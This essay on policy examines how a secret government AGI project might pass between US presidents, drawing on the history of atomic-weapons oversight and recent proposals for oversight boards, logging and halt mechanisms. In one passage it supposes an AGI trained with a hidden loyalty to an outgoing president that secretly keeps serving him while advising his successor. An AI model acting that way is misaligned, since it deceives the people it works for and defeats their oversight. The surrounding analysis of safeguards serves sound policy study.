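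A thief would still need chips and electricity to run a stolen model, and a great deal of both to run millions of copies. If models' time horizons double every four months, a model stolen at the inauguration would have one-eighth the time horizon of the newest models a year later. It would be most dangerous in the first months, or in the hands of someone with enough computing power to improve it.

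An election changes less if companies hold the weights. The new president gains the government's contracts and legal powers, while the company's chief executive keeps the model. The company can check the president, as Anthropic did when it refused some of the Pentagon's uses in 2026, but it can also be dangerous because nobody elected its managers. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, says that a private AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's board. It considers a company less likely than a government project to dominate the world, because the state can watch the company and seize it. It expects a government to do so hastily if a company built AGI first.

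A president who had not seized the company would depend on what it disclosed. METR had far better access to Anthropic than most outsiders. Yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. Even the unredacted material left both METR and Anthropic's own researchers very uncertain. The government could demand more, but officials would first have to know what to ask for.

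### One project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have examined whether Western governments should merge their AGI efforts into a single project. They find that merging would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but they are unsure how it would affect China, which might respond by speeding up its own work. A single project would be easier to guard because it would offer fewer targets and have more money for security. It would also be more valuable to spies, who would try harder and earlier to break in.

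Davidson and Hadshar are more confident about how a single project would affect power. No rival would have both the skill to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would work more closely with the White House. Officials could set up checks and balances through policy, but a later leader could reverse them, whereas competitors restrain each other whether or not the president approves. They lean against a single project for this reason, but insist that nobody should be confident either way.

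Forethought's note on world government, by contrast, argues that if the first AGI project is likely to end up governing the world, it would be better for a coalition of democratic governments to run it than for a company. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the note considers only that scenario and does not claim that a government project is best overall.

If there were several AGI projects, a president-elect who distrusted a briefing from one could ask a competing project whether the claims were plausible. Obama, by contrast, could hear about Olympic Games only from people who were running it or had started it. But the president-elect would have more briefings to absorb, from companies with their own products to sell.

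### Two dangers in an election

An incumbent might use the system to stay in office, even without robot soldiers. Forethought suggests that exclusive access to advanced AI could improve propaganda and political strategy enough to weaken a democracy gradually. McGuire notes that officials can already buy Americans' location records, financial transactions and browsing histories from commercial brokers without a warrant, and that AI now makes it cheap to analyze all of it. He also expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 election. In that case, a president with a secret AGI project would be campaigning on AI policy with information the challenger lacked.

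The danger that an outgoing president would misuse an AGI system would last until the inauguration. When Pelosi asked about the nuclear arsenal in January 2021, General Milley could tell her that the president did not launch the weapons alone. Nobody could give the same assurance about an AGI system that only the president's own team could operate.

An incumbent could also leave office on time and still bind a successor. The builders of an AGI decide whose instructions it follows. If it serves whoever holds the presidency, as the access lists do, control passes to the new president at noon with everything else. If they trained it on one president's preferences, it would keep applying them until the new team noticed and retrained it, much as Kennedy had to keep Eisenhower's war plan until his own was ready. A hidden loyalty would be worse. The new president could take advice for months from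 a system that still served the old one, and would probably use that system to help look for the problem. No weapon has produced this kind of lock-in, which is so far only a theoretical possibility.

The opposite danger is that the new president does not understand the system. Truman's briefing on the atomic bomb lasted 45 minutes. METR's professional AI researchers had 11 weeks at Anthropic, almost exactly the length of a transition, and still could not say with confidence how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A president-elect choosing a cabinet in the same weeks would do worse. He might accept whatever the project's managers told him, or dismiss an alarming briefing because it came from the people he had just beaten.

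A new president might also discard the safeguards. He could easily see limits on an AGI as the other party's politics and revoke them at once, as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. But making safeguards harder for a new president to remove would also make it easier for an outgoing president to make his own preferences last by passing them off as safeguards.

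### The sceptics' case

The warnings come mostly from a small group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe or the overthrow of the government within six months. The article calls his view an outlier even among people who fear such risks. It adds that most of the group expects the worst dangers in a few years, and that the group's premises are hotly contested.

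Sceptics can also point out that a coup by exclusive access requires one group to be far ahead, and at the moment no company is. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra is 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one test. As long as the gap stays that small, a president who misused one company's system would face opponents with something nearly as good. This is the strongest objection for now, but it would fail if one project began to improve itself much faster than the others, or if the government merged the projects.

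Institutions may also adopt AI slowly, however well it does on tests. In a trial by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, the best agent completed 12 percent of a set of realistic professional tasks. Safety filters lowered some scores, but every model scored zero on the legal tasks. A president could not replace the government's lawyers with these systems. Forethought's note also lists the possibility that not much happens after AGI, because bottlenecks slow its progress and governments cope with it. But adoption can speed up in a crisis, and people who would abuse AI need it to work in only a few places.

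Hatz's review collects the main objections to the nuclear comparison. A bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Because AI is software, it is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead the work, development is faster than it was for the bomb, and governments do not agree on AI's dangers as they broadly did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. The bomb is also a single case, so there is no way to test which decisions mattered.

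These differences rule out copying nuclear institutions wholesale. Hatz argues that the comparison still helps show what would fail. The Soviet theft of American secrets, for example, is a warning against plans that rely on keeping AI research hidden. The history of presidential handovers applies better to AGI than the technical parallels do, because it concerns how officials behave. Dulles did not tell Kennedy about American missiles, and Helms did not mention the CIA's toxins to Nixon's reviewers. Neither omission depended on the technology involved, and officials running an AGI project would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

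## What rules could make such a handover safer?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is the closest thing to a law for handing over a secret weapons program. It transferred the atomic bomb program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, to oversee the Commission. Both bodies lasted about three decades.

### Five commissioners and eighteen members of Congress

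The president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one of them as chairman. After the first two years, commissioners served five-year terms, with one seat opening each year. The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but not for disagreement. If nobody resigned early, a new president would not have appointed a majority until about two and a half years after taking office.

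The president still made the final decisions on weapons. At least once a year he had to decide how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Commission would produce, so production could not continue indefinitely under a predecessor's decision. He also settled any dispute between the Commission and the armed services.

The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five seats in either group. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hire its own experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee had about 20 staff members on average, when Congress limited most committees to ten. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. From 1951 the Commission had to wait thirty days before sharing secret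 atomic data with another country, which gave Congress time to object.

Other members of Congress knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

### 1953 and 1961

On the day of Eisenhower's inauguration, the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, offered him his resignation. Dean (1953) wrote that the commissioners' terms were meant to achieve "continuity of operation", but that the chairman should serve at the president's pleasure. Eisenhower kept him for more than five months. Dean had already planned to retire, but stayed until 30 June to give the president time to find a successor, according to Physics Today's *Strauss Named AEC Chairman* (1953). Time reported that Eisenhower's adviser Lewis Strauss began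 the search in March, and that Eisenhower chose Strauss after the half-dozen candidates Strauss had lined up all backed out.

The official who had told Eisenhower about the hydrogen bomb test in November was therefore still in office in the spring to answer his questions, though Truman had appointed him. Eisenhower also heard from the Joint Committee, whose acting chairman brought him its staff's criticism of the Commission the day after the inauguration. The committee's view was one-sided, because its leaders wanted more hydrogen bombs, faster. Obama had no such outside opinion on the cyber operation against Iran.

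Strauss soon exposed a weakness in the design. He took the job on condition that Robert Oppenheimer have no influence in the Commission, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *AEC and Oppenheimer*. In 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance. Overlapping terms had kept the dissenter, Truman appointee Henry Smyth, on the Commission, but he could not block the decision alone.

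Strauss also remained the president's personal adviser. When the Joint Committee asked for certain information, he refused, saying that this would breach the confidentiality of his advice to Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the committee's opposition to him, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee agreed to his successor, John McCone, only after he assured it that he shared its views on running the Commission. McCone then supported the committee's programs even when they conflicted with Eisenhower's budget policy. The committee's right to information had depended on the chairman's loyalties, and it addressed this by winning over the next chairman.

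McCone left when Kennedy took office, and Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had helped discover plutonium, replaced him. Little is on record about their handover. In the weeks after the 1960 election, several members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little to prevent unauthorized use. They reported to Kennedy in February 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

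The Commission could do less for Kennedy, because the war plan and the commanders' advance authority, which he most urgently needed to understand, were outside its control. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the act did not regulate the use of nuclear weapons, and that the military had custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward.

### Why Congress abolished both

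By the early 1970s the Commission was both promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety, which critics called a conflict of interest. In the fall of 1974 Gerald Ford signed a law that split the Commission into a safety regulator and an agency for energy research and development.

The Joint Committee had grown too close to the officials it supervised. As early as 1960 one of its members, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found that it and the Commission often settled important policies by negotiation, without public debate. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee in August 1977.

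The main complaints did not include how the program passed between presidents. Part of the system survives in the U.S. Code, where *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* requires the Secretary of Energy to keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction "fully and currently informed". In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the old committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not revive it.

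Green and Rosenthal's history gives a reason to doubt that a copy of the committee would work as well. The committee was fairly passive in its first three years, though it already had the same legal right to information. It became powerful because its members stayed for years, mostly agreed with one another and insisted on using that right.

### Two recent designs

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed plan for a government AGI project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to reduce the danger if it does. Her plan centers on a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding authority. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new scale or to use a finished one internally.

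Approval would come at fixed checkpoints, such as before the main training run, before internal use, and before officials give the model access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the rule to cause pauses.

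Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once by telling one designated person. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, with a written justification within the hour, and the board would decide whether to resume. Because a saboteur could abuse this power, she also offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. The president could order a halt too, but only through the same designated person, because the computers would have no outside connection.

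The plan also includes an audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, to check whether managers followed the safety rules, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Employees who disagreed with their managers could argue their case anonymously through a representative. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a 1959 intelligence alert system that cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

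Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* covers the more likely case in which agencies use AI without one central project. It recommends writing rules for military and surveillance AI into Congress's annual defense and intelligence bills. Agencies would log what their AI systems do, and software would flag suspicious behavior to a court or congressional committee. The paper also recommends drafting a plan for a "coup-proof" government AI project in advance, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. The plan would include outside audits, a governing board with several stakeholders, and sunset clauses that end the project's authority on a set date.

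Neither proposal addresses a change of president. Hastings-Woodhouse plans for stolen model weights, Chinese AGI and a coup from inside the project, but not for an ordinary election, and she leaves the general problem of concentrated power outside her scope. Under her plan, the authority to halt training would pass to a new president at noon on 20 January, but the president could not use it until someone explained whom to contact.

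Some of Forethought's ideas would help with a handover. It proposes treating the AI logs as federal records, which stay with the agency when a president leaves, while the president's own papers go to the National Archives. The new team could therefore read the logs on its first day. Forethought also proposes a sunset clause but doesn't suggest a date. The clause could also help if Congress set the date about six months after an inauguration, because the new president would then have to examine the project and ask for its renewal.

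### What the Supreme Court left of fixed terms

An oversight board can check a new president only if he cannot dismiss its members at will. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended. He did not accuse them of any of the faults the law required for removal, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

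On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions from removal at will. The law it struck down allowed removal on the same three grounds as the Atomic Energy Act, in the same words. If Congress recreated the Atomic Energy Commission with those terms today, a president could very probably dismiss all five members on the first day in office.

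On the same day, the Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, upholding their protection from removal because of what it called the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AGI board would have no such tradition. The Court also left open whether protection applies to certain specialized courts and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), to "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department. A project's chief auditor might be an inferior officer, but the ruling has put the protection of those officers in doubt as well.

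A fixed term still decides when a seat comes open, and a new president may keep a holdover, as Eisenhower kept Dean. Congress can also still require Senate consent, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote. These rules could partly replace job security. Suppose a board had five seats, with no more than three for one party, and needed four votes to approve the next stage of training. A president who fired the two members from the other party would leave three, too few to approve anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president could still stop the project at will, but would need the agreement of others to speed it up.

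Nobody has tested whether the courts would accept such a limit on a weapons program. The Congressional Research Service also warns that rules of this kind could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

### Five rules the record suggests

The rules below are inferences from the history of the bomb and later programs. No law requires them in this form, and neither Hastings-Woodhouse nor Forethought proposes them for a change of president.

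Officials should brief both nominees on the program before the election. In 1960 this would have kept Nixon from suspecting that Kennedy was exploiting a secret briefing on Cuba, though it would probably not have prevented the Bay of Pigs. The rule also has a political drawback that Eisenhower foresaw in 1952, when he insisted that secret briefings must not limit what he could say. A nominee who learned of a hidden AGI project could hardly campaign against it. Congress could reduce this problem by making the project's existence public and keeping only its details secret, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission.

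The outgoing team should also write an inventory of pending irreversible steps, with the date of each and the name of the person who can stop it. The classified summary provided for in the transition law may leave out a system that is still in development. Truman could have learned from an up-to-date list in July 1945 that two bombs would be ready within days of each other and that the second needed no further order. For an AGI project, the list would include training runs about to start, new powers planned for the model, promises to companies or allies, and every copy of the weights. But people can leave things off a list, as Helms did with the CIA's toxins, so someone outside the program would have to check the inventory against the computers.

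Between the election and the inauguration, the president should take no major step without first telling the winner, who would have no veto. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would define a major step. In an emergency, the president could give notice within 48 hours afterward, as with the written finding for a covert action.

This rule would have covered fewer past cases than it seems to. It would have applied to the Joint Chiefs' approval of the nuclear war plan in December 1960, and Kennedy might have learned nine months sooner how rigid the plan was. It would have missed the 1952 hydrogen bomb test, which took place three days before the election despite complaints about the timing from some of the advisers who wanted to postpone it. Officials who disliked the rule could avoid it by finishing their work in October. Congress could start the period at the party conventions instead, but the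 president would then have to inform two nominees, including the one who would lose.

Congress should limit spending on the next stage until the new president decides, as it did with the B-1 bomber in 1976. For AGI, a limit could delay a new data center or an expensive training run, but it would not stop officials from copying a finished model or giving it new tasks, which cost little by comparison. If private companies owned the models, the limit would delay only the government's purchases while the companies kept training.

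Some people who know the program should have terms that overlap the election. Dean's example shows the advantage, but Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell also kept their jobs when Kennedy took over, and they brought the Cuban invasion plan with them. Holdovers who run a program have good reason to defend it, so at least one holdover should be an independent inspector.

A president can easily remove inspectors inside the executive branch. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general within days of taking office, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law required. A president cannot fire Congress's own staff, so a new joint committee could keep technical experts through every presidential election, although they could only question and report. The earlier joint committee could also threaten to block some executive actions, but the Supreme Court ended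 that kind of veto in 1983.

### What the rules would cost

Chief Justice John Roberts gave the main democratic objection in *Slaughter*. Officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, he wrote, because only then can voters hold the president responsible for what those officials do. The objection applies fully to a board that could overrule a president elected on a promise to change the AGI project. It also applies to the old Joint Committee, which Green and Rosenthal found largely free from control even by the rest of Congress.

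This objection is much weaker against the rules on briefings, the inventory and notice to the winner, which give the next president information without taking away any power. A spending limit during the transition mostly restrains the outgoing president, whom voters can no longer punish. The design with five seats and four votes falls in between, because a new president could always shut the project down but might need the support of a member of the other party to expand it. People who think the country must reach AGI quickly would object to that.

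Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. In January 1953, two weeks before Eisenhower's inauguration, the physicist John Wheeler lost a few pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The Joint Committee's staff had sent him the pages for comment while preparing its study of the Commission. Nobody found them, and Eisenhower was furious. To form an independent opinion, the committee had needed people outside the Commission to handle the Commission's most dangerous secrets.

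The risk from briefing nominees would be smaller. Two nominees and their running mates would add four people to the list, and none would need technical documents. The briefings would not have to include the model weights, which a foreign spy would want most. A nominee could still reveal that the project exists or how far it has progressed, and might gain votes by doing so. If Congress had already made the project public, a nominee would have less to reveal.

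The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Forethought concedes in a footnote that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and prefers safeguards that do not slow adoption much. If an American project froze completely for the 74 days from the election to the inauguration, a rival that started level would reach time horizons about 1.5 times as long, assuming they kept doubling every four months. An American project that began more than 74 days ahead would keep a smaller lead. The notice rule would cause less delay because it requires no freeze, and a president who thought a step urgent could take it after telling the election winner.

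A rival would know the dates of any fixed pause years in advance and could time a theft or threat to coincide with it. The project would therefore have to keep its security staff on duty and continue its defensive work throughout the pause.

Judging the risk of delay requires knowing how close the rival is, and the people who want to continue often supply that estimate. In 1952 Edward Teller warned that the Soviets might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb, and he turned out to be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate office to track foreign AI projects, because the people building AI could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. A new president deciding whether to resume training would need to hear from that office before hearing from the project's managers.
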